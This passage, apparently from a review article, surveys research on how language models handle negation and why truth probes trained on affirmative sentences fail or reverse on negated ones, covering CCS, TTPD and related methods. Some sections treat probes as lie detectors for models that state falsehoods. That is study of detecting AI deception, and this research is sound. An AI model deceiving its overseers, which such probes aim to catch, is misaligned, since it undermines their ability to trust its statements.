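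**Later feed-forward layers turn the concept into an answer.** Attention supplies "America", but the answer may need to be a city. Feed-forward layers from about 17 to 25 promote specific words that fit, such as "London" and "Paris". This step is the least certain, because the researchers inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found components they could interpret for only eight. One such component, on a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, promoted "Windows" and ".exe".

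Evidence from older and smaller models adds little. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) also locates negation in a few middle-layer attention heads, but removing them had only a tiny effect on outside data, and that effect had the opposite sign.

### Heads that restore the affirmative answer

If the middle layers process "not" correctly, the model's errors must arise later. Using the same method, Zhou and colleagues found that switching off attention around layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B made the model better at negated prompts. They call the heads responsible "shortcut heads" because they bypass the negation and promote words that usually go with the negated word. On "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", these heads make "frog" more likely again.

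The researchers then switched off attention in every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last. Starting at layer 17 raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. The other five models reached between 64.2% and 68.7%, and the best starting layer was always in the second half of the model. Accuracy on affirmative prompts stayed close to normal, so the gain didn't come from a general push towards the other answer. Each model's figure comes from the starting layer that scored best on these same prompts, so the figures are slightly too high.

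The ablation removes only about a third of Llama's errors. Shortcut heads therefore cause some of the failures but can't explain all of them, unless the method also disables useful heads. A cruder test that skipped the later layers brought Llama to only 53.6%, which fits the idea that the feed-forward parts of those layers help process the negated concept.

A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to process "not", and researchers find a similar gap when they compare truth probes with answers on negated facts. But Zhou and colleagues studied how a model continues an unfinished phrase, while researchers apply truth probes to complete statements. The prompts were also short, with an explicit negation right next to the words it negates. The experiments don't show what happens to a "not" several clauses away, or in a much larger model.

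### A different balance in Gemma 3

Yoon and colleagues examined the internals of Gemma 3-12B, an open chat model from Google, and attributed a larger role to suppression. They first examined cases where the model had successfully changed its answer. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", information about "not" moves first to the words that specify the kind of answer wanted ("the capital of") and from there to the end of the prompt.

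At the end of the prompt, "not" shifts the activation in nearly the same direction whatever the question. When the researchers subtracted this shift at one middle layer, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The shift sets off three changes in later layers:

1. Some heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens the recall of "Madrid".
2. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the right category.
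3. Feed-forward units promote particular members of that category, such as "Paris".

The third change looks like construction, but the units tend to promote the same few candidates whatever the original answer was. When the most favoured candidate is the answer to be avoided, the model is especially likely to repeat it. The model also repeated its original answer more often when it had been more confident in it.

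In the failed cases, all of these mechanisms were active but too weak. One head reduced its attention to the "Spain" position from 36% to 9% in successful cases, but only from 38% to 17% in failed ones. Yoon and colleagues interpret this as insufficient suppression, but their follow-up suggests that the feed-forward units matter more. Removing what the selected heads took from words like "Spain" fixed only 5% of the failures, while doubling the change in the selected units fixed 41%. The researchers had selected these units because they widened the gap between the new answer and the old one, so doubling the change may have raised the score for "Paris", lowered the score for "Madrid", or both.

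The two studies' results probably differ partly because they asked models for different things. A model can represent "not a gas" as the natural opposite of "gas", but "not Madrid" only excludes one city out of thousands, which leaves the model little to construct. Ordinary test sentences for truth probes, such as "Paris is not in Spain", are more like "not Madrid".

In both studies, the models responded to "not", but something else outweighed the response. Yoon and colleagues strengthened the response by training Gemma to exaggerate its reaction to "not", especially where its original answer had been more confident. The share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97% on the kind of question used in training and from 47% to 85% on five other kinds, with almost no loss of general ability.

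### Negation inside a word

In words like "unhappy", "careless" and "afebrile", a prefix or suffix does the negating, which linguists call affixal negation. These words are a particular problem for language models because tokenizers often split them in places that ignore their structure. If a whole word like "unhappy" is one token, there is no separate "not" for attention to move, and the model must get the negated meaning from what it learned about that token.

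Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, found that models can on the whole reliably recognise the meaning of affixal negation, despite the implausible splits. Other results suggest that affixal negation is still somewhat harder for models than "not". Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, tested small models on questions about passages with negation. Llama-3.2-3B answered 56.4% correctly when the negation was affixal and 60.5% when it was a single word such as "not".

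Tan and Blanco also gave models extra training in predicting whether the next sentence would contain a negation. Examples of affixal negation, such as "careless", improved accuracy on this test the most. They raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, from 54.1% to 68.0%, while single-word examples raised it to 65.2%. Affixal examples still helped most when all the training sets had equal numbers of sentences and distinct negation words. Learning affixal negations evidently helps a model with other negations, which hints at a shared representation but doesn't demonstrate one.

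*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) seems to show the reverse order of difficulty. It tested 29 models on whether certain conclusions followed from sentences with "probably", "might" and "must". The models got 52.3% right when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", and 33.6% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, while its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that…?" often invites agreement, and the model may have read the question that way. If so, the result is weak evidence about how it processes "not".

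None of these studies traced affixal negation through the layers of a model. Zhou and colleagues leave it for future work, so we don't yet know whether models process "unhappy" with the same mechanism as "not happy".

### Features for negation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that expresses each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and many respond to something a person can name. If a model has a general representation of negation, an SAE may capture it in a single feature.

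Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, found such features in three open models. They ran pairs of sentences that differed only in negation, such as "He is not happy with the price" and "He is happy with the price", and selected features that were more active on the negated version. They then added or subtracted one feature while the model translated a sentence. With English sentences, adding the feature put a negation into 84% to 97% of translations, and subtracting it removed the negation from 91% to 95%. A translation counted as a success only if it also kept the rest of the content. The same features mostly worked for French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences, although the Llama feature was weaker on Vietnamese.

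The three features respond to different tokens. The Gemma-3-4B feature, at layer 4, is active on the negation word itself, which is the cue in clinical terms. The Llama-3.1-8B feature, at layer 13, is active on the words that the negation applies to, which is closer to the scope. The Qwen3.5-9B feature is active on both. The Llama result fits the account by Zhou and colleagues, in which the negated words already carry the information when attention around layer 14 reads them.

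Some evidence suggests that the representation is broader than the word "not". In 44 cases across six models, the normal translation of a negated Chinese sentence used a word like "unwilling" instead of an explicit negation. Subtracting the model's average negation direction, a simpler relative of the SAE feature, reversed the meaning in 68% of these cases, for example from "unwilling" to "want". This shows that one direction can control several ways of expressing "not", but because the Chinese sentences contained an explicit negation, it doesn't show how a model reads "unwilling" in its input.

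A negation feature, like assertion status, doesn't by itself indicate whether a sentence is true. A truth probe relies on the model combining the negation with the core claim, and the direction that separates true from false can differ between affirmative and negated sentences.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) found a similar feature using medical text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, they trained SAEs on layer 20 activations from Google's Gemma-2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers. One feature was labelled "Negation or Lack of Association", and a language model given only this label predicted which texts would activate the feature with an F1 of 0.97. The two published examples are "The drug did not alter the resting membrane potential of the cells" and a sentence about a burn patient that includes "no effect on fluid balance". Both describe something that had no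 effect, which differs from a doctor's note that a patient has no fever. Most of the training text also came from exam questions instead of hospital records. O'Neill and colleagues report no test of whether changing this feature alters the model's output, so the feature may respond to certain wordings without affecting the model's answers.

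## Do truth probes trained on plain sentences work on negated ones?

Probes trained only on affirmative sentences often fail on negated ones, and sometimes rank false negated sentences above true ones. The outcome varies with the model and layer, and researchers disagree about how much of the failure comes from the probe and how much from the model.

### The original probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) wanted a probe that would work on any subject, so for *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* they collected 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they filled in sentences from a table and made some false by using a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote true sentences and then the opposite of each, such as "The sky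 is often clear when it's going to rain". Few of the sentences contained a negation.

The probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, which can learn more complicated patterns than a linear probe. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy at the language model's best layer was 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B. The same network reached only 54% when it used BERT's representations of the sentences.

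The paper also lists the probe's readings for a few extra sentences, including two negated ones. "Humans don't need water" got 0.03 and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" got 0.08. Both sentences are false, so the low readings are correct. However, a probe that gave every negated sentence a low score would also have been right on both, and the list contains no true negated sentence to rule this out.

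### Below-chance accuracy on negated facts

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes on LLaMA-30B, an older Meta model with 60 layers, and added a seventh set of 10,000 sentences about capital cities. They used three late layers and kept the best of ten probes for each dataset and layer, which probably makes the scores slightly too high. They then negated some of the science and company sentences to get sentences like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the negated sentences were true.

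| Test sentences | Training sentences | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | affirmative, other topics | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.826 |
| Negated facts | affirmative, other topics | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.408 |
| Negated facts | affirmative, all topics, plus negated companies | 0.601 | 0.568 | 0.526 |
| Plain companies | affirmative, other topics | 0.742 | 0.766 | 0.722 |
| Negated companies | affirmative, other topics | 0.431 | 0.460 | 0.555 |
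| Negated companies | affirmative, all topics, plus negated facts | 0.596 | 0.629 | 0.567 |

If half of the test sentences are true, a probe's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(t - f)$$

where $t$ is the share of true sentences that the probe labels true and $f$ is the share of false sentences that it labels true. If the readings have nothing to do with truth, $t$ equals $f$ and the accuracy is 0.5 whatever the cut-off. An accuracy of 0.373 therefore means that the probe labelled false sentences "true" more often than it did true ones, by 25 percentage points. Like an AUROC below 0.5, this points to real information with the sign reversed.

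Chance could explain part of the company results. A probe guessing at random on the 550 negated company sentences would score between about 0.46 and 0.54 in 95% of cases. The score of 0.460 is therefore borderline, while 0.431 is too low to be explained by guessing. The results on scientific facts are clearer, because accuracy was far below 0.5 at all three layers.

The reversal was only partial. If the probes had tracked the core claim as reliably as they did on plain facts, they would have scored about 0.18 on the negated sentences. They may have followed the core claim on some sentences and the truth of the whole statement on others. They may also have given most negated sentences the same label, which pulls accuracy towards 0.5 even if the ranking is completely reversed. The cut-off can affect accuracy on unfamiliar sentences. When Azaria and Mitchell tested their probe on sentences that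 OPT-6.7B had written, moving the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.88 raised accuracy at one layer from 64% to 71%. AUROC would have distinguished the two explanations, but Levinstein and Herrmann report only accuracy for the negated sentences.

They next added the affirmative versions of the test sentences and the negated sentences from the other topic to the training data. Accuracy on negated facts rose to between 0.53 and 0.60. This is weak evidence that training on negation doesn't help, because the 550 negated company sentences made up only about 3% of the training data. The affirmative versions may even have hurt accuracy, since a probe trained to give "The earth orbits the sun" a high score could also give the negated sentence a high score if the two activations are similar.

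Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negated examples would probably produce better probes. Their deeper objection is that probes have to be trained on sentences with undisputed labels, and on those sentences truth coincides with other properties, such as "true and contains no negation" or "commonly believed". Neither property would explain the low scores on negated facts. A probe that tracked "true and contains no negation" would label every negated sentence false and score 0.5. A probe that tracked common belief would do well, since most people believe that the earth isn't flat. Scores below 0.5 require a property that stays roughly the same when "not" is added, such as whether the claim without "not" is true, or how closely the words in the sentence are associated.

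### Contrast-consistent search

Some probes are trained without labels, using negation as the training signal. The best known is contrast-consistent search (CCS), from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). It attaches both answers to a yes-no question to make a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One must be true and the other false, even if the researcher doesn't know which.

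CCS first subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No", to stop the probe from simply detecting the last word. It then looks for a probe that minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

Here $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probe's readings for the "Yes" and "No" versions. The first term, the consistency loss, is zero if the two readings add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes the smaller reading towards zero. The confidence loss alone isn't enough either, because a probe that always output 0 would make it zero.

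| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under CCS, a probe that responds only to the core claim has a high loss because it gives both members of a pair the same score. CCS therefore rules out the error that would explain the supervised probes' reversed scores.

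The last two rows of the table have the same loss, so CCS training doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and reported the higher accuracy. Accuracy reported this way can't fall below 50%, and a probe that gets every answer backwards scores 100%. They also describe a way to choose the assignment without labels, using sentences joined by "and".

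Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews and general-knowledge questions. Its accuracy across five models averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Putting wrongly answered questions before the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS had its lowest average, 61.7%, on GPT-J, the only one of the five built like today's chat models, in which tokens can't attend to later ones.

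### Why other features satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-no property of a question can be consistent in this way, although the method assumes that few features other than truth are. For example, let $h$ be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has a consistency loss of $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. Its confidence loss is also 0, because one of the two readings is always 0. The probe therefore has a perfect loss but carries no information about whether the answer is correct.

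If $h$ is 1 for every question, the probe only detects which answer the text ends with, or which sentence contains the "not". Levinstein and Herrmann add "believed by most people", which also flips under negation. Another of their examples, "true and commonly believed", fits less well. If a claim is true but little known, neither the claim nor its negation has this property, so a probe for it would assign 0 to each and have a high consistency loss.

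The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that they can be linear. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments with Chinchilla-70B, a Google DeepMind model. In one, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS's accuracy at classifying whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and in many training runs the probe sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word.

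A less artificial version added the opinion of a character named Alice, as in "Alice thinks it is positive". CCS then learned Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. The effect was weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, where the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similarly clear result. They conclude that CCS finds the most prominent feature, which may not be truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that subtracting the averages removes the most obvious difference between the two texts, but the next most obvious one may not be the model's knowledge.

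### CCS on sentences with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on LLaMA-30B, pairing each plain sentence with its negation instead of using the "Yes" and "No" answers. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score.

Probes with a hidden layer had often learned to detect the negation. At layer 56, their average reading was 0.990 for affirmative sentences and 0.012 for negated ones. About half of each group was true, so a probe that tracked truth would have averaged about 0.5 on both. At layer 52, the averages were 0.389 and 0.601 and the accuracy was 50.2%, so the probe must have learned some other feature there.

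The first version of Levinstein and Herrmann's paper gave the impression that all the CCS probes detected negation. The published version corrects this after a reader pointed out that the linear probes could not separate the two groups. After the subtraction, both groups have an average activation of zero, so any linear probe's total $w \cdot h + b$ has the same average for both, which makes a clean split impossible. A network with a hidden layer can still use other differences, such as how widely the activations spread. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, the same researchers' shorter account of the work, reports that the linear probes nevertheless scored only 53% to 56%. These probes had found directions with a low loss that were unrelated to truth.

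These results are a strong reason not to rely on a low CCS loss. They don't invalidate the earlier accuracies, which were measured on a different model and on film reviews with an answer attached, rather than on short sentences with "not".

### A consistency test for harmful and safe statements

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) keeps the CCS loss and adds a check on the trained probe. The method, Polarity-Aware CCS, uses pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as "Men should not show vulnerability" and "Men can show vulnerability and be respected". Each statement is followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", which gives four readings per pair. The readings are $s^+$ and $s^-$ for the safe statement, and $h^+$ and $h^-$ for the harmful one.

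A consistent probe should treat agreement with the safe statement like disagreement with the harmful one, so $s^+$ should be close to $h^-$, and $s^-$ close to $h^+$. The first metric, polar consistency, measures the distance between them:

$$PC = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s^+ - h^-)^2 + (s^- - h^+)^2\big] \cdot \operatorname{sign}(s^+ - h^+) \cdot \operatorname{sign}(h^- - s^-)$$

(The last difference follows the paper's text, because the printed formula subtracts a term from itself.) The best value is zero, and a negative value means that the "Yes" and "No" versions favour opposite statements. The second metric, the contradiction index, is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

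$$CI = s^+ h^+ + s^- h^-$$

If the probe gives readings of 0.92 and 0.08 on the safe statement and 0.11 and 0.89 on the harmful one, PC is 0.001 and CI is 0.17. PC is also near zero if the probe consistently favours the harmful statement, or if all four readings are 0.5. Neither metric is enough by itself, so Sadiekh and colleagues recommend using both together with the probe's accuracy.

They tested 16 models, from small BERT models with 110 million parameters to Gemma 2 with 9 billion. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers, compared with 1.6% in the smaller models. In the larger models, the layers that reached this accuracy had a median CI of 0.41. A probe that always answers 0.5 has a CI of 0.5, so even these layers were not very consistent.

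The most informative result comes from a control that replaced "not" with the meaningless marker "ttt", as in "Men should ttt show vulnerability". In the larger models, this changed PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322 on average, compared with differences of only 0.030 and 0.073 between negated and reworded pairs. Accuracy also fell in models that had separated the original statements well, but not consistently in the others. The word "not" appeared in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so detecting it would hardly have helped. The probes that worked must have used the effect of "not" on the rest of the sentence, although some of the drop could come from the oddness of the marker.

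This is good evidence that a probe trained without labels can respond to the meaning of "not". But a probe could separate these statements by whether they are respectful or insulting, so the result isn't evidence about truth. The pairs are also looser than strict negations. For example, "Women are not suited for leadership roles" is paired with "Women excel in leadership roles", which is a stronger claim than "Women are suited for leadership roles".

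### Does the failure come from the model?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) disagree with Levinstein and Herrmann about why probes fail on negation. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, they argue that a simple probe is good enough, and that it fails on negation when the model doesn't represent truth in the same way for affirmative and negated sentences.

One study trained probes on affirmative sentences about a topic and tested them on the negations of those sentences, so the facts stayed the same and only the form changed. It covered six topics and used four kinds of probe, including logistic regression and a network like Azaria and Mitchell's, on the base and chat versions of four Llama models. A probe passed on a topic if its AUROC was above 0.5.

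| Model | Topics passed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, both versions | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, both versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chat version | 6 |

From the chat version of Llama-2-13B onwards, the four kinds of probe gave nearly the same results. On the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B, all four passed on every topic. Mistral-7B, a model from another company, did about as well as the mid-sized Llama models. The same probes failed on one model and passed on another, so probe design cannot fully explain the results.

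However, the pass mark is so low that a probe with an AUROC of 0.51 counts as a success, though it would be useless in practice. Bao and colleagues also trained probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, to check that the probes weren't creating a truth direction themselves. One of the four reached an AUROC of 0.58 on affirmative sentences about animals, which would have been a pass in the negation test. The number of topics passed therefore shows where full reversals stopped, not how well the probes worked.

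The trend with capability is also less certain than it looks, because the eight models come from four sizes and two generations, so size, training data and general ability changed together. The choice of layer may also have affected the results. Bao and colleagues used the layer where true and false statements, including negated ones, were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. This favours layers where a probe has a good chance of passing. For Llama-2-7B, they used layer 12, where true and false statements separated clearly only for Spanish translations. Azaria and Mitchell had reached 83% on the same model at layer 16, so the model's complete failure in the later test may be partly due to the layer.

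Levinstein and Herrmann's choice of layers is open to a similar objection. Readers of their shorter account commented that middle layers usually work better for abstract features than the late ones they had used. Azaria and Mitchell's probes for Llama-2-7B were likewise more accurate in the middle layer (83%) than in the last (71%). Bao and colleagues did not test LLaMA-30B or such late layers, so they have not shown that the original failure came from that model. Poulis and colleagues found both outcomes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where probes trained on plain facts ranked negated ones almost perfectly in reverse in layers 4 to 10 but correctly in middle layers.

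A probe can also fail on negated statements when the model does represent which of them are true. Laubrock trained probes on the base versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. Probes trained on negated statements separated true ones from false ones perfectly. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements usually scored false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus (AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16). *Social Priors* fitted a direction in Qwen3-32B to both kinds of sentence, and it had an AUROC of 1.0 on each.

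Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes can score below chance on negated sentences in a real model, but not that the model lacks a representation of truth or that supervised probes can't learn to handle "not". Bao and colleagues found that the problem is smaller in some models. When a probe fails to transfer, this only means that the direction it learned from affirmative sentences doesn't work on negated ones. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains the failure with two directions, one that tracks truth in both kinds of sentence and one whose relation to truth reverses under negation.

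## Why does a probe's reading reverse under negation, and can it be repaired?

Inserting "not" into a sentence reverses its truth value but leaves its core claim unchanged. A model's activations can carry information about both, and *Truth is Universal* gives a formula for how the two combine. The formula explains why a probe trained on affirmative sentences can rank false negated sentences above true ones in one model, score at chance in another and work well in a third.

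### Two directions for truth

Write $h$ for a statement's activation at the last token. The formula is

$$h = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation of statements of the same kind, such as all negated statements about cities. $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. $t_G$ is the general truth direction, which shifts all true statements the same way. $t_P$ is the polarity-sensitive truth direction, which shifts true affirmative statements one way and true negated statements the opposite way.

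Putting in the two values of $p$ gives

$$h_{\text{affirmative}} = \mu + \tau\,(t_G + t_P), \qquad h_{\text{negated}} = \mu + \tau\,(t_G - t_P)$$

So true and false affirmative statements separate along $t_G + t_P$, while true and false negated statements separate along $t_G - t_P$. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns $t_G + t_P$.

The product $\tau p$ is the truth value of the core claim. For example, "Paris is not in Spain" is true ($\tau = 1$) and negated ($p = -1$), so $\tau p = -1$, and its core claim, "Paris is in Spain", is false.

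Half of the affirmative statements and half of the negated ones lie at each end of $t_P$, so despite its name, it doesn't detect the word "not". Any information in the model about whether a statement contains "not" is in the difference between the averages $\mu$ for the two kinds of statement.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested Llama-2 on four sentences about each city, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not". They searched for the directions along which contrasting sentences differ most relative to their overall spread. On held-out cities, the first direction separated true from false statements, the second separated true from false core claims, and the third separated affirmative from negated sentences. This clean separation is good support for the formula, but the right angles between the directions are not, because the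 method always produces them.

### A worked example

Take a difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements. Apart from a constant factor, its direction is $w = t_G + t_P$. Its score on a negated statement, after subtracting the average for negated statements, is

$$w \cdot (h - \mu) = \tau\,(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \tau\left(|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2\right)$$

The cross terms cancel, so the sign depends only on which of the two vectors is longer. The table shows the three possible cases for activations with two numbers.

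| Case | $t_G$ | $t_P$ | $w$ | True affirmative | True negated | False negated | Reading of negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t_P$ longer | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | −3 | 3 | reversed |
| Equal lengths | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | 8 | 0 | 0 | chance |
| $t_P$ shorter | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 3 | −3 | correct |

In the first row, a true negated statement lies at $t_G - t_P = (1, -2)$, so its score is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3. All three probes separate affirmative statements perfectly, so testing on those statements alone can't distinguish the three cases. A probe that used only $t_G$, the first of the two numbers, would be right in every row.

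Real statements scatter around these points. If the lengths are equal, the AUROC on negated statements would therefore be around 0.5. In the other two cases, it depends on how wide the scatter is compared with the gap.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, fitted a direction to affirmative statements at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Its AUROC was 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction $t_G$ reached 0.954 on the negated ones. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415, so they point in partly opposite directions (−1 would be exactly opposite). According to the formula, a negative cosine means that $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$. If the affirmative and negated directions are equally long, $t_P$ is about 1.6 times as long as $t_G$, which puts this model in the first row.

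A second test by Vicidomini supports the same conclusion. Vicidomini computed the main direction of difference in a mix of affirmative and negated pairs, without using polarity labels. At layer 15, this direction was almost parallel to $t_P$ (cosine 0.959) and only weakly aligned with $t_G$ (0.157). In this model, the truth of the core claim affects the activations more than the truth of the whole sentence does.

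### Truth and close association

Marks and Tegmark had described the same geometry before the formula existed. They inserted "not" into each of their statements about cities and plotted LLaMA-2-13B's activations for the original and negated statements along the two directions in which the activations varied most. In early layers, the direction from false to true in the original statements was opposite to that in the negated ones. The two directions then rotated until they were at right angles, and in later layers they lined up.

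The explanation uses two features. One correlates with truth in both sets of sentences, and the other correlates with truth in the affirmative set but with falsehood in the negated set. If the second feature dominates the activations, true and false sentences separate in opposite directions in the two sets. If the first dominates, they separate in the same direction, and if both are prominent, the two directions are roughly at right angles. These cases are the three rows of the worked example, where the first feature corresponds to $t_G$ and the second to $t_P$.

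The second feature could be the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark suggest, which is a weaker interpretation of $t_P$ than the truth of the core claim. We can't tell which interpretation is right from sentences about cities, because the country most closely associated with a city is nearly always the correct one. A better test would use false core claims whose terms are closely associated, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", along with their negations.

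Their number sentences show that a reversal can occur without the word "not". In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false sentences was also opposite for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In LLaMA-2-70B, it was the same for both.

The obvious remedy is to train the probe on both affirmative and negated sentences. A feature that correlates with truth in half of the training data and with falsehood in the other half does not help predict the labels, so the probe has to rely on other features. When Marks and Tegmark added negated city sentences to the training data, average accuracy on the other datasets rose, mostly because of gains on other negated sentences, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'". However, the difference-in-means probe trained on both sets of city sentences did poorly on the 70B model, for unexplained reasons.

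They also added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements to see whether the model would then label them true. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding the negated city sentences to the training data raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85 for the difference-in-means direction and from 0.13 to 0.33 for logistic regression. But adding "smaller than" sentences to "larger than" sentences cut the effect of the difference-in-means direction from 0.71 to 0.26, even though it made the probes more accurate. Training on opposites seems fairly dependable for improving a probe's readings, but not for finding the direction the model uses.

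### The repair: learn truth and polarity together

*Truth is Universal* proposes a classifier called TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. It needs true and false statements of both polarities, with a label for each property. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), which uses the method to study which features drive a model's answers, describes it in three steps:

1. Subtract the average activation from the activations.
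2. Use linear regression to work out how much of each activation depends on the truth label and how much on polarity, and keep the truth component, $t_G$.
3. Classify a statement as true if its activation has a positive projection on $t_G$, and as false otherwise.

In the first row of the worked example, the affirmative direction is (1, 2) and the negated one is (1, −2). Half their sum is (1, 0), which is $t_G$, and half their difference is (0, 2), which is $t_P$. With equal numbers of each kind of statement, the regression computes the same half-sum and half-difference. Its $t_G$ also has the same direction as a difference-in-means probe trained on all the statements, because the $t_P$ terms cancel within each average. This fits Bao and colleagues' observation that TTPD behaves like such a probe. Most of the repair therefore comes from balanced training data, and a simple probe trained on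 the same data should get most of the benefit.

The developers tested TTPD on simple factual statements and on 52 more realistic scenarios, in which the model itself outputs a falsehood after some preliminary context. In an early account of the work, they reported 95 ± 2% accuracy on these scenarios for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, compared with 79 ± 8% for logistic regression and 73 ± 12% for contrast-consistent search (CCS).

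TTPD's reported scores vary between versions of the work. The published abstract gives 94% for both the factual statements and the realistic lies, and the researchers' slides give 93.8 ± 1.5% for the scenarios. The abstract on the conference's website gives 95% for simple lies and 82% for realistic ones, which are respectively 12 and 11 percentage points better than an earlier approach. TTPD comes out ahead in every version, but its score on realistic lies is less certain than it would seem from any one version.

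Logistic regression could plausibly do worse because of how it picks a direction. Marks and Tegmark point out that it finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. If another feature overlaps with truth in the training set, logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the overlap. The tilt helps on sentences like those in the training set but may hurt on different ones. The result also depends on a setting that penalises large weights, which TTPD doesn't have. *Decodability is Not Causality* leaves logistic regression out of its main analysis because of this dependence.

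CCS should do well if the formula is complete. Let $c$ be +1 if the core claim is true and −1 if it is false. After the subtraction of averages, an affirmative sentence lies at $c\,(t_G + t_P)$ and its negation at $c\,(t_P - t_G)$. CCS looks for a probe that gives the two sentences opposite scores, so the scores must add up to zero:

$$w \cdot c\,(t_G + t_P) + w \cdot c\,(t_P - t_G) = 2c\; w \cdot t_P = 0$$

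The solution is a direction at right angles to $t_P$, which leaves only $t_G$ if those two directions are the only ones. Schouten and Bloem found that one reason CCS can settle on another property in practice is that part of its loss favours directions with high variance, whether or not they are about truth. On a dataset about everyday causes and effects, the direction with the strongest contrast tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant.

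TTPD's first step has a practical weakness. Researchers who know that a sentence belongs to a negated set can subtract the average for that set, but sentences in ordinary use come without this information. If the averages for affirmative and negated sentences lie at different points along $t_G$, one cut-off may not suit both. An AUROC calculated separately for each polarity, like the perfect scores that *Social Priors* reports for Qwen3-32B, would hide this problem because a constant shift does not affect it. The TTPD paper lists as future work a robust way to tell from the activations whether a model treats a statement as affirmative, negated or neither.

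### The reversal depends on the layer

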